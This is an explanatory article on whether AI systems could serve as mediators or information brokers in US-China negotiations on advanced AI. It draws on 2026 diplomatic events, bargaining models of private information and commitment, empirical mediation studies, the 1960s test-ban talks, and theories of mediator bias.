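# Could AI mediators help rival states reach and keep agreements on advanced AI?

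## What stands between rival states and an agreement on advanced AI?

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit states to rules about how they develop, test or use the most capable AI systems. The United States and China matter most to any such agreement because their companies build most of those systems. The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have accepted no limit on its development. States have long turned to mediation when negotiations between rivals stall. A mediator is a third party that both sides accept and that helps them negotiate but cannot bind them to an outcome. Under recent proposals, an AI system would do part of the mediator's work. What such a system could contribute depends on why rivals fail to agree.

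### Where the United States and China stand

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new round of talks on AI safety. Their governments had tried this once before, in Geneva in 2024, but with different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the earlier talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington put its National Security Council and State Department in charge and treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Some former American officials also argue for talks on the grounds that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), which is a reason for Beijing to say little in them.

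The first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump took place in September during a round of trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then travelled to Washington. On the day of their White House meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But Xi used the meeting to call for safeguards (The Business Times, *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, 2026).

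The visit produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government can contact the other about AI incidents. The two official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November". The White House also used the term "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz adds that nobody had made clear which incidents would warrant a call.

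US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel before the summit, described the dialogue more fully in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

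On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On November 20 Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

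The Chinese account is less detailed. *China Focus* (2026), a report of the meeting by the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Compliance would be hard to check in any case, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile strike whether a person approved it.

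It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. The session had not yet taken place on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Xinhua's and AsiaOne's reports from Shenzhen cover the leaders' meeting but do not mention a separate session of officials or any document from one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

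One obstacle is administrative. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". But even with well-staffed agencies, states would still face two older problems, which political scientists first studied in wars.

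### Why bargaining fails when a deal would help both sides

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a piece of territory, and can divide it however they like. If they fight, the first state wins all of it with probability *p*, but war destroys value worth *c*₁ to the first state and *c*₂ to the second. On average, the first state gets *p* − *c*₁ from war and the second gets 1 − *p* − *c*₂. These add up to less than 1, so there is always a peaceful division that leaves both states at least as well off as fighting would. Any division that gives the first state between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂ does this. It is therefore puzzling that states ever fight.

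In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rival states fail to reach agreements. The first is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength, likely losses or intentions and the other does not. Resolve, a state's willingness to bear the losses of conflict instead of conceding, is especially hard to verify because satellites can't photograph it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will later gain by breaking it.

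*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) works through a small example of the first problem. The first state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and if the second state refuses, they fight. Everyone knows that fighting would cost the first state 0.1. The second state's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5, and only the second state knows which. The first state thinks the two are equally likely.

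The second state accepts any demand up to *p* plus its own cost, because that leaves it at least what it expects from war. The first state therefore has only two demands worth considering: *p* + 0.1, which either kind of opponent accepts, and *p* + 0.5, which only a high-cost opponent accepts. Fey and Ramsay leave *p* open; setting it at 0.4 gives the following payoffs for the first state.

| The first state demands | If the second state's cost is 0.1 | If the second state's cost is 0.5 | Average |
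|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | deal, 0.5 | deal, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | war, 0.3 | deal, 0.9 | 0.6 |

Neither state has made a mistake when the first state makes the tough demand and accepts a 50% risk of war, because it gains 0.1 on average compared with the mild demand. The second state loses 0.2 on average, and the difference of 0.1 is the average loss from war.

If *q* is the chance that the second state's cost is high, the tough demand yields *p* − 0.1 + 0.6*q* on average and the mild one yields *p* + 0.1, so the first state gambles whenever *q* is above one third. The danger would disappear if the first state believed that *q* was below one third, even if it never learned the second state's actual cost.

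The second state would gladly tell the first that it is tough, but the first has no reason to believe it. If the first state believed whatever it heard, a high-cost opponent that admitted its weakness would face the demand of 0.9 and keep 0.1, while one that claimed to be tough would face the demand of 0.5 and keep 0.5. Every high-cost state would therefore make the same claim as a low-cost one, and the first state would learn nothing from it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Making them carries no penalty, so listeners believe them only when the speaker has reason to be truthful. With cheap talk added, Fey and Ramsay find the same tough demand and the same risk of war. They also show that the two sides have the same incentive to lie to a mediator who knows only what they choose to disclose.

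### The same problem in a contest over AI

In a model of bargaining over AI, an unrestrained race can take the place of war, as can a confrontation that grows out of such a race, such as sabotage of data centres. The states bargain over the advantage that advanced AI would bring, and the terms cover how much computing power each may use and what each may build with it. The probability *p* becomes the first state's chance of coming out ahead if talks fail. The costs include the money spent, a higher risk of accidents from haste, and the danger that the contest turns violent.

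Suppose Washington is making the demand and cannot tell whether a prolonged race would hurt Beijing a little or a great deal. Tough terms might be a cap on computing power that preserves the current American lead. China might sign if it were short of chips and worried about accidents, but would refuse if its own chip industry were close to catching up. Given the numbers above, Washington does best to insist on the cap, even though half the time the race then continues when milder terms would have stopped it.

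American officials already have to guess how good China's chips are. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. If he is right, a long race would be expensive for Beijing and hard bargaining might succeed, but it would fail if Chinese chips are better than he believes. Beijing cannot settle the question with an announcement, because it would claim good progress in either case. It cannot easily offer proof either, since anything that convinced Washington would also reveal where China is weak. The former officials in Chow's report hoped to learn about those weaknesses through talks.

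The war model fits AI only loosely in places. A war begins on a particular day, whereas the AI race continues while diplomats meet, so a government that rejects an offer sees no immediate penalty. The second state in the example also knows its own costs exactly, whereas no government knows how likely a hurried AI programme is to end in disaster. If both governments are guessing, complete honesty between them would not improve their guesses. The prize may also be impossible to divide directly. If the first state to build some decisive system took nearly everything, the two sides would have to divide it through promises to share benefits or hold back, and those promises would be subject to the second problem.

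### Promises that a state will later want to break

In this example, both sides know each other's costs perfectly and are considering a limit on training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. They value outcomes on the same scale as before, again with illustrative numbers. If both keep the limit, each gets 0.5. If they race from the start, the leading side gets 0.4 and the trailing side 0.3, so both prefer the limit.

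The leader could also sign, wait a year while the trailing side lets its own programme run down, and then start a large training run in secret. It would still own its chips from before the limit, and a year of better algorithms would get more out of them. Suppose this gives the leader 0.7 and the trailing side 0.1. The leader would break the limit, because it prefers 0.7 to the 0.5 it gets from keeping it. The trailing side can foresee this, and it refuses to sign because it would end up with 0.1, compared with 0.3 from racing. They race, and both are worse off than under a limit that each of them wanted.

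The leading state's sincerity today does not help, because its government cannot bind itself or its successors to resist the temptation next year. Better information about present costs does not help either, since the obstacle is a future incentive that everyone already understands. A trailing state might also cheat to catch up, and the leading state might refuse to sign for that reason. The chip rules of November 16 are a mild example of a government changing the balance when it chooses to. None of the understandings reported from Shenzhen would stop Washington from tightening those rules again, or Beijing from responding with its controls on rare earths, the metals that electronics makers need.

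No court can punish great powers for breaking an agreement the way a domestic court can punish parties within a country, so a limit on training has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side must prefer to keep it without being forced. In the example, that means lowering the leader's payoff from cheating below 0.5. Suppose the trailing side would discover a secret run within weeks and could restart its own programme in time. Cheating might then bring the leader only 0.45, and the leader would keep the limit out of self-interest. Verification, which means checking whether a party does what it agreed to do, can therefore make an otherwise worthless promise workable, provided that it is fast and the other side has kept the means to respond. But an inspector who can see enough of a data centre to rule out a forbidden run may also see the methods that the owner most wants to hide.

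### What a mediator does, and what an AI system might do

The 2026 arrangements between China and the United States are bilateral, and reports of them describe no role for a third party. If the two governments brought one in, they would first have to decide how much power to give it. Under mediation, each government could refuse terms for its AI programme at any stage, but under arbitration it would give up that right because the third party's decision is binding.

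Mediators work in three styles, which differ in how much they intrude. In facilitation, the mediator carries messages between the parties, often after direct contact has broken down. In formulation, the mediator also proposes terms. In manipulation, the mediator uses rewards or threats. Fey and Ramsay make nearly the same distinctions, which they call information, procedural and directive mediation, and define each precisely in a bargaining model. In their model, facilitation adds a third player who can only talk, formulation changes the rules about who may propose what, and manipulation changes the payoffs.

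In their numerical example, a facilitator can prevent the war only by changing what the first state believes, so that it puts the chance of a high-cost opponent below one third. A formulator with sole control over proposals could propose only the 0.5 division. The first state would accept, since war is worth only 0.3 to it, but it would rather have kept the chance to demand 0.9. A manipulator could offer the first state a benefit worth a little over 0.1 for making the mild demand, or threaten it with a loss of the same size for making the tough one. Over AI, the benefit might be access to chips or relief from tariffs, and few third parties can offer enough of either to persuade the United States or China.

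An AI system could contribute to mediation in several ways, and the arguments for and against depend heavily on which one is meant. The most modest is to assist a human mediator. The system might translate, summarise positions or search for combinations of terms that neither delegation has considered, while a person decides what to pass on and takes responsibility for it. The two governments would trust that person much as they would without the software, but they would still want to know who could read the information entered into it.

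An AI mediator would itself talk with the parties, carry messages and propose terms, which covers facilitation and formulation. It could use manipulation only if some government or organisation gave it resources to offer or withhold, and the parties would then be dealing with that backer. When the parties are its only source of information, they have as much reason to mislead it as they would a human envoy. They would also need to be confident that its developer, quite possibly an American or Chinese company, had not built in a preference for one side.

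An AI information broker would have the much narrower job of examining confidential material and reporting only the facts that both sides had agreed to disclose. Given a data centre's records, for example, it might report that no training run in the past three months had exceeded the agreed limit, and reveal nothing else about the owner's training. It would not carry offers or propose terms. Because it would check the records itself instead of taking a government's word, it could establish facts that a government's assurances could not, and it could help with the commitment problem by revealing a breach early. Both uses require each government to trust that the records are complete and that the system leaks nothing. If the broker did report a breach, the two governments would still have to decide how to respond.

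## How often does mediation between states succeed?

Political scientists have measured the results of mediation between hostile states for decades, but they have not arrived at a single success rate because they disagree about which disputes to include and what counts as success. A more useful measure is how much likelier an agreement becomes when a mediator takes part. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, estimated the increase at 11 to 43 percentage points, depending on the data and on how one accounts for the fact that mediators don't enter disputes at random.

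### What counts as a dispute and as a success

Much of the research uses the records of the International Crisis Behavior project (ICB). Its researchers count a crisis, with or without fighting, when a government sees a threat to its basic values, thinks military hostilities have become more likely and believes it has limited time to respond. The version Beardsley used covers 440 crises between 1918 and 2002, and a third party mediated in 30% of them.

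SHERFACS, another large data set, covers conflicts from 1937 to 1985 and divides each into phases, such as the dispute before any fighting, the hostilities and the aftermath. A third party mediated in 20% of the 1,446 phases between states. The share is 58% in a data set that includes only conflicts with significant use of force, so a claim that most international conflicts are mediated may be based on wars alone.

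Definitions of success vary as much. For ICB crises, Beardsley counts a formal agreement if a treaty, armistice or ceasefire ended the crisis, but for SHERFACS a partial settlement is enough. Under either rule, the underlying dispute may continue. ICB's researchers also apply a stricter test by judging whether mediation was the most important factor in reducing tension. SHERFACS doesn't include that judgement, so Beardsley treats mediation there as effective if the conflict phase ended without escalation or the collapse of one side. Mediation that achieved nothing could therefore count as effective if the conflict stayed quiet for other reasons.

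The Militarized Interstate Disputes data list occasions on which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, most of them far short of war. The Issue Correlates of War project lists official claims, such as those to territory another state holds, whether or not either side ever threatened force. The contest over AI is more like a long-running claim with no shooting than a border war, but the main comparisons of mediation styles use ICB crises.

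### Agreements with and without a mediator

*Third-party techniques for preventing conflict escalation and promoting peaceful settlement* (Dixon, 1996) compared seven types of outside intervention in conflicts, from public appeals and fact-finding to peacekeeping and court rulings. It used 688 disputes from the SHERFACS dataset, most of them after 1945, with 1,683 phases whose outcome was known. Mediation and efforts to open or maintain lines of communication worked best. Mediation roughly doubled the odds that a phase would end in a peaceful settlement, and help with communication raised them by about 60%. Doubling the odds would raise a one-in-four chance of settlement to two in five.

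The categories were loose, though. Mediation included binding arbitration, and a dispute could count as settled if it had faded away or become part of a larger one.

*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) uses both crisis records and an experiment. In the ICB records, mediated crises more often ended in compromise and agreement than unmediated ones, and tension between the parties tended to fall in the long run. In the experiment, 212 students at the University of Maryland negotiated by computer in a crisis loosely based on the 1981 border conflict between Ecuador and Peru, with one student playing each country. Some pairs had no mediator, some had a facilitator who could only pass messages and act as a sounding board, and some had a manipulator who could also change what each outcome was worth to the players, through changes presented as aid or sanctions.

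Pairs of players reached agreement more often with a mediator, whether a facilitator or a manipulator, than without one. But only the manipulator shortened the crisis and improved the players' results, and the facilitator may have lowered their average payoff.

The experiment is valuable because the researchers decided which pairs got a mediator, so the mediated pairs did not start with easier or harder disputes than the others. Its weakness as evidence about AI agreements is that, as Beardsley notes, any deal took effect automatically, and the students could not sign a limit and then break it. The experiment therefore tests whether mediation helps when the sides have private information, but not whether it helps with the commitment problem.

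*Mediation style and crisis outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues, 2006) is the fullest comparison of the three styles in real crises, using ICB data from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did most to raise the chance of a formal agreement and to end the crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension in the long term. Druckman and Waters (2006), in *Research Digest*, place formulation between the other two for agreements and crisis management, and add that it did not reduce tension afterwards. Their explanation is that outside pressure produces agreements but is less helpful for revealing each side's constraints.

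Without a backer's resources, an AI mediator could use only the two mediation styles that are less effective at producing formal agreements. It would be better suited to preventing misunderstandings, the aim Bessent gave for the US-China dialogue, than to getting states to sign a limit on AI.

### Easy cases and hard cases

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David and received much of the credit for the peace that followed. Beardsley doubts that Carter deserved all of it, because peace may have been fairly close anyway. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already angered Arab allies by travelling to Jerusalem in 1977, and both sides wanted a good chance of success before they entered such a public negotiation.

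In the Congo war of 1998 to 2002, the United Nations, the European Union, the Organization for African Unity and several others tried to mediate and failed, and South Africa needed several rounds before the parties reached a durable agreement. Seven states and multiple rebel groups were fighting, so even an excellent mediator would probably have failed at first.

In both cases, mediated disputes differ from unmediated ones before the mediator arrives, which distorts comparisons between them. This selection effect can completely hide a real benefit of mediation. In the invented example below, there are 200 disputes, half of them easy to settle and half hard, and mediators take 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones.

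| | Settled with a mediator | Settled without a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard disputes | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All disputes | 50 of 100 (50%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Mediators raise the settlement rate by 10 percentage points in easy disputes and 20 in hard ones, but someone who read only the bottom row would conclude that they do harm. If mediators had instead taken 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, with the same success rates for each kind, the settlement rate would have been 80% with mediation and 32% without it. That 48-point gap would be more than three times the true average benefit of 15 points.

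Which of these distortions occurs depends partly on what "hard" means. If it means deadly, hard conflicts attract mediators. *Democratic Third Parties, Conflict Intensity, and International Mediation* (2021) treats this as well established, but finds an exception in civil wars since 1946. The study pairs every year of every war with every state that might have mediated, which gives 294,807 combinations, and mediation occurred in only 0.14% of them. Democracies were more likely than other states to mediate when deaths were low, but the difference disappeared above about 1,000 battle deaths a year. The study suggests this is because voters punish leaders for failed interventions. A democracy's good record as a mediator may therefore be partly due to which wars it chose to mediate.

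Beardsley also finds that heavy immediate losses make mediation more likely. But a dispute can also be hard because the parties know little about each other, would lose little from a long conflict, or cannot trust each other's promises. Disputes of this sort attract fewer mediators. Mediation gives an outsider inside knowledge and some influence over the terms, so governments are reluctant to accept it when they expect the talks to fail.

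### What remains after correction

The simplest way to correct for selection is to compare disputes with similar recorded features. In the ICB data, mediation's estimated effect on the probability of a formal agreement rose from 32 to 36 percentage points when Beardsley controlled for the features that attract mediators, so the uncorrected estimate had apparently understated the benefit slightly.

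Controls cannot account for features that nobody measured, such as a leader's private wish for a way out. Beardsley therefore also estimated two equations together, one for whether a dispute gets a mediator and one for whether it ends in agreement, and allowed their unmeasured influences to be correlated. In SHERFACS the correlation was about −0.5, meaning that the unmeasured features that made mediation more likely also made agreement less likely, as in the table above. Allowing for this correlation raised the estimated effect of mediation from 11 points to 43. The ICB data showed no clear sign of such a correlation.

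The jump to 43 points deserves some suspicion. Ordinary controls had raised the underlying coefficient in SHERFACS by only about a quarter, so nearly all of the increase comes from the joint model's inferences about unobserved factors. Those inferences depend on variables that are supposed to affect whether mediators come but not whether the parties agree. Beardsley used the war's region and death toll, which could easily affect both.

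The evidence that mediation leads to more agreements is stronger than the evidence on the size of the effect. Mediation was associated with more agreements in both data sets under every specification, and also in the student experiment, where selection could not have produced the result. Beardsley reports that an analysis allowing for selection confirmed the findings on style and formal agreements, including the ranking of styles.

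Some mediation fails because one party never wanted it to work. A government that is losing heavily may accept a mediator to rest its army, and Beardsley suspects that some combatants in Congo did this while they sold minerals and recruited. In general, mediation was more likely when the immediate losses from fighting were high, but formal agreements were less likely once Beardsley held mediation constant. The result for agreements depended on how Beardsley measured losses, and it did not appear when the measure was the number of deaths.

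### From crises to a contest over technology

Beardsley warns against applying these results to disputes that have not reached a crisis. The data leave out rivals who settle their differences quietly, so they cover only cases in which direct talks were already in trouble. The United States and China are talking about AI, and neither faces a deadline or an immediate prospect of fighting over it. The results would be more relevant if, say, one government blamed the other for an AI-run attack on its power grid and threatened to retaliate. Carrying messages in the first hours of such a crisis would be familiar work for a mediator, unlike negotiating a cap on computing power over several years.

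Stalling would also work differently in AI talks. In a war, a pause in the fighting gives both armies a rest, and a mediator can at least try to monitor it. Talks do not pause an AI race, so a government that expects to gain ground could prolong them for as long as that helps it. A mediator might therefore need an interim freeze on AI development before anything else, and would need a way to check it.

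Beardsley found that mediation appeared to succeed more often between states with roughly equal capabilities, presumably because each could hurt the other badly, but this finding is too fragile to rely on. The relationship did not show up among mediated crises alone and emerged only after a correction for selection. For that correction, Beardsley assumed a perfect positive correlation between the unmeasured factors that bring in a mediator and those that favour success. The analysis of formal agreements estimated this correlation instead, and it came out negative. The two analyses have different outcomes, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the negative estimate gives reason to doubt the assumption.

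The same model suggests that mediation fails more often when the balance of power is shifting fast, as it might if one country's AI research suddenly accelerated. That estimate is just as fragile, although it is consistent with the commitment problem.

The evidence on manipulation is also hard to apply to agreements on advanced AI. Great powers are the most effective mediators in Beardsley's data because they have the most to offer and to threaten, and few outsiders have that advantage over Washington or Beijing. Beardsley also found only three ICB crises in which someone asked for mediation and no one provided it. There is therefore little shortage for cheap, plentiful AI mediators to fill, unless governments would accept AI mediation in disputes where they would refuse a human mediator.

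Crises between states have also changed. *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises* (Wilkenfeld and Quinn, 2019) describes a growing "gray zone" between peace and war, in which major powers act against each other indirectly, often through proxies and in ways that are hard to attribute. An AI rivalry that involved sabotage or the theft of models would resemble these gray-zone conflicts more than the border wars of the twentieth century.

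Wilkenfeld and Quinn's early results, for crises between 1990 and 2015, are mixed. When proxies took part, mediation was more likely (69%, compared with 35% otherwise), but a formal agreement was less likely (13%, compared with 35%). Mediators therefore tended to work where agreements were rare, so a raw comparison would understate how much they helped. When Wilkenfeld and Quinn considered proxies and mediation together, mediation still helped. In long-running rivalries, however, they found a strong benefit from mediation during the Cold War but not afterwards.

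### The neutral states in the test-ban talks

Arms control talks resemble negotiations over AI more closely than talks to end most wars do, because the parties bargain over what each may build or test. The third parties in the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s also faced a problem much like checking AI training. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to stop testing, but seismographs of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore demanded inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies.

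In March 1962 a disarmament conference opened in Geneva. Its members included eight countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). A month later the eight submitted a joint memorandum proposing to build on existing national seismic stations and create an international commission of scientists to examine the data and report on suspicious events. A country under suspicion could invite the commission to visit.

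The memorandum was an example of formulation. It gave the two sides a text to discuss when they had little else in common, but it was vague about whether a country could refuse a visit. Moscow took the visits to be voluntary, while Washington wanted them to be compulsory. The vague wording made the proposal acceptable to both but left their main disagreement unresolved. By early 1963 the two governments were arguing over the number of inspections, with the Soviet Union offering two or three a year and the United States asking for seven.

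They never closed that gap. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow without the eight neutral states and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty did not cover underground tests or create a scientific commission. The neutral states had kept a compromise under discussion and added to the pressure for a treaty, but the superpowers reached agreement by dropping the underground ban, which needed a trusted third party to check compliance.

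Sweden kept working on that part, building up expertise in seismology. In 1976 it persuaded the Geneva conference to set up a group of scientific experts, which spent the next two decades testing ways for countries to exchange seismic data. The group's work contributed to the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty, which provides for on-site inspections, has never entered into force, but its monitoring stations already operate.

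## Must a mediator be neutral to be believed?

The eight countries that tried to broker a test ban belonged to neither bloc, and many diplomats and scholars have thought that a mediator needs that kind of neutrality. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that neutrality can make a mediator less credible. One of a mediator's main tasks is to persuade one side that the other will fight unless given a concession. According to Kydd, a mediator who cares only about peace has such a strong motive to say this that nobody should believe it. The argument matters for AI because developers would probably present an AI mediator as having no stake in the terms.

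### Two warnings about an opponent's resolve

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to persuade its military rulers to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell their leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that the British would fight and that the United States would support them. Galtieri replied that the British would not fight, so the warning failed even though it was true.

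Haig believed that a broker had to be neutral and tried to act that way, though he later admitted that he sympathized with the British. Haig's warning gave Galtieri little reason to change his mind, because someone who wanted Argentina out of the islands would have given it whether or not he believed it.

In June 1999, after months of NATO bombing over Serbia's treatment of the Kosovo Albanians, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milošević believed them because Russia sided with Serbia and would not have urged it to give up more than it had to.

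Kydd cites a rival account of the Kosovo case, in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little. A larger problem is that neither case involves a neutral mediator. The cases suggest, unsurprisingly, that people distrust their opponent's friends and listen to their own. Kydd relies on a model for the claim that they should also distrust a mediator who favours neither side.

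### Why a peacemaker would exaggerate

Two states dispute something worth 1. The holder has 0.6 of it, as Argentina had the islands, and the challenger has 0.4. In a conflict, the holder would win with probability 0.4 and the challenger with probability 0.6. The challenger's losses from fighting would be between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely, and only the challenger knows the value. Fighting gives the challenger 0.6 minus these losses on average, so it would rather fight than accept the present division if the losses are below 0.2. Such a challenger is resolute, and one with higher losses is reluctant. The holder initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the challenger is reluctant.

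The mediator then receives evidence about which kind of challenger the holder faces, but the evidence is wrong 40% of the time. If the holder saw this evidence, its belief would rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4. After hearing from the mediator, the holder makes a final offer, and the challenger accepts or fights.

With no mediator, the holder does best by proposing to keep 0.45, which carries a 12.5% risk of conflict. (This assumes Kydd's figure of 0.3 for the holder's loss from conflict.) The table shows what happens if the holder believes the mediator.

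| What the mediator has learned | What it tells the holder | Share the holder proposes to keep | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger is probably reluctant | The truth | 0.50 | 20% |
| Challenger is probably reluctant | "Probably resolute" | 0.42 | 3% |
| Challenger is probably resolute | The truth | 0.42 | 5% |
| Challenger is probably resolute | "Probably reluctant" | 0.50 | 30% |

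A mediator who wants only peace will always describe the challenger as resolute, because doing so makes conflict less likely whatever the mediator has learned. The holder can work this out, so it ignores the warning and the risk of conflict stays at 12.5%.

A mediator that also cares about the holder's share has a reason to be honest. Kydd measures this bias on a scale where 0 means no interest in the terms and 1 means the mediator values the holder's share as much as the holder does. When the challenger is probably reluctant, honesty lets the holder keep more in any deal but makes conflict more likely. If conflict also lowers the mediator's payoff by 0.3, the mediator will tell the truth only if its bias is above 0.78. Above an upper limit of 1.38, it would encourage the holder to stand firm when the holder, knowing the same facts, would rather concede.

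A bias of 0.78 is a strong preference, but a weaker one is enough if the mediator minds conflict less. If its loss from conflict were only 0.1, any bias between 0.26 and 0.46 would keep it honest. Its credibility depends on how much it wants good terms compared with how much it wants to avoid a fight.

But honest advice does not always make peace more likely. In this example the mediator is equally likely to receive either kind of evidence, so honest advice leads to a 20% risk of conflict half the time and a 5% risk the other half, which averages to 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. The holder still gains a little because its offers suit its opponent better. Kydd's general statement that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict holds in other cases of the model. For instance, if the challenger's cost could be as high as 0.7, honest advice would cut the risk from 29% to 21%.

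Kydd also explains why good mediators may be scarce. The ideal mediator sympathises with the listener and knows a lot about the listener's opponent, a combination that is rare. Haig could judge British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, but that work had also made him sympathetic to them. A mediator friendly to Beijing with reliable knowledge of American AI laboratories would be just as hard to find.

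### What counts as impartial

Using a similar model, Rauchhaus (2006) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*. He found that biased and impartial mediators can both be effective, but that impartial ones generally do better. The models differ mainly in how they define impartiality. Kydd's unbiased mediator has no preference about the terms, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers a division somewhere between the two settlements under discussion.

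In Fey and Ramsay's example, an opponent with high costs would accept a demand of either 0.5 or 0.9, and one with low costs would accept only 0.5. A mediator that judges deals by their distance from its ideal of 0.75 would have no reason to lie about the opponent's costs. If it learns that they are high, telling the truth leads to a deal at 0.9, which it prefers to the deal at 0.5 that a lie would produce. If it learns that they are low, a lie would lead to war instead of a deal.

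Under Kydd's definition, that mediator leans towards the first state, since it prefers 0.9 to 0.5. The two models therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A moderate preference does not guarantee honesty, however. A mediator whose ideal was 0.6 would also be impartial in Rauchhaus's sense, but it would prefer the deal at 0.5 and so be tempted to exaggerate.

Kydd (2005) points out in *The Honest Broker* that a mediator who cares only about avoiding war is ineffective in both models, and also in a third by the political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam.

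### When the fear is cheating

*The Honest Broker* considers a different kind of doubt, in which each side would like to cooperate but suspects that the other will take advantage of it. The mediator knows something about how each side has behaved before, and it privately tells each one whether the other can be trusted.

Here bias does harm, because a mediator that favours one side wants the other to cooperate even if it will be cheated, and so cannot credibly reassure it. A mediator that cares only about cooperation also lacks credibility, because it will vouch for each side whether or not that side is trustworthy. In a single dispute, both sides can believe a mediator only if it would rather see no deal than a deal that either side exploits. Kydd traces this attitude to a preference for moderate outcomes, combined with a dislike of conflict that is not too strong.

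Mediating repeatedly can make up for limited bias. If clients permanently drop a mediator who has vouched for a cheat, the mediator has a reputation to protect. Kydd gives the example of medieval trade fairs, where private judges kept records of merchants accused of wrongdoing, and others could consult those records before making a bargain.

In talks on limiting AI training, a mediator whose bias makes it believable about a rival's resolve may still be useless for calming fears of a secret training run. If everyone already knows that one side will gain by cheating, no mediator can truthfully reassure the other side.

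### What real mediations show

Rauchhaus tested the theory on the SHERFACS conflicts Dixon had used, but separated mediators who mainly supplied information from those who drafted and promoted settlements. Coders rated each third party's bias on a five-point scale, using evidence such as aid, public statements and past relations with the disputants. Impartial mediators generally outperformed biased ones, and mediation that addressed private information did better than coercive intervention.

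Other studies favour biased mediators. Kydd cites work by Christopher Gelpi on crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits Kydd's prediction that a biased mediator succeeds by getting concessions from the side it favours. In 2008, Burcu Savun distinguished absolute bias, a mediator's closeness to one side, from relative bias, which compares its ties to both. According to Menninga's *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023), Savun argued that relative bias matters more. A country with strong trade links to both Washington and Beijing, for example, would have a large absolute bias towards each but perhaps little relative bias. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, reports that Savun's measure of bias relied heavily on trade and that mediators with close ties were more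 successful.

In civil wars, it matters which side the mediator favours. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, reports that between 1989 and 2003, mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective at producing settlements. Those who favoured the rebels had no effect on whether the parties reached agreement, as Menninga notes. Svensson's explanation is that a peace deal gives rebels recognition and power, which the government fears they will misuse, and that rebels ease this fear by accepting a mediator friendly to the government.

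The United States and China are both recognised governments, so this finding does not apply to them directly, but its reasoning might. In the earlier example of a training limit, the leading state had more to gain from cheating. It could partly reassure the trailing state by accepting a mediator closer to that state.

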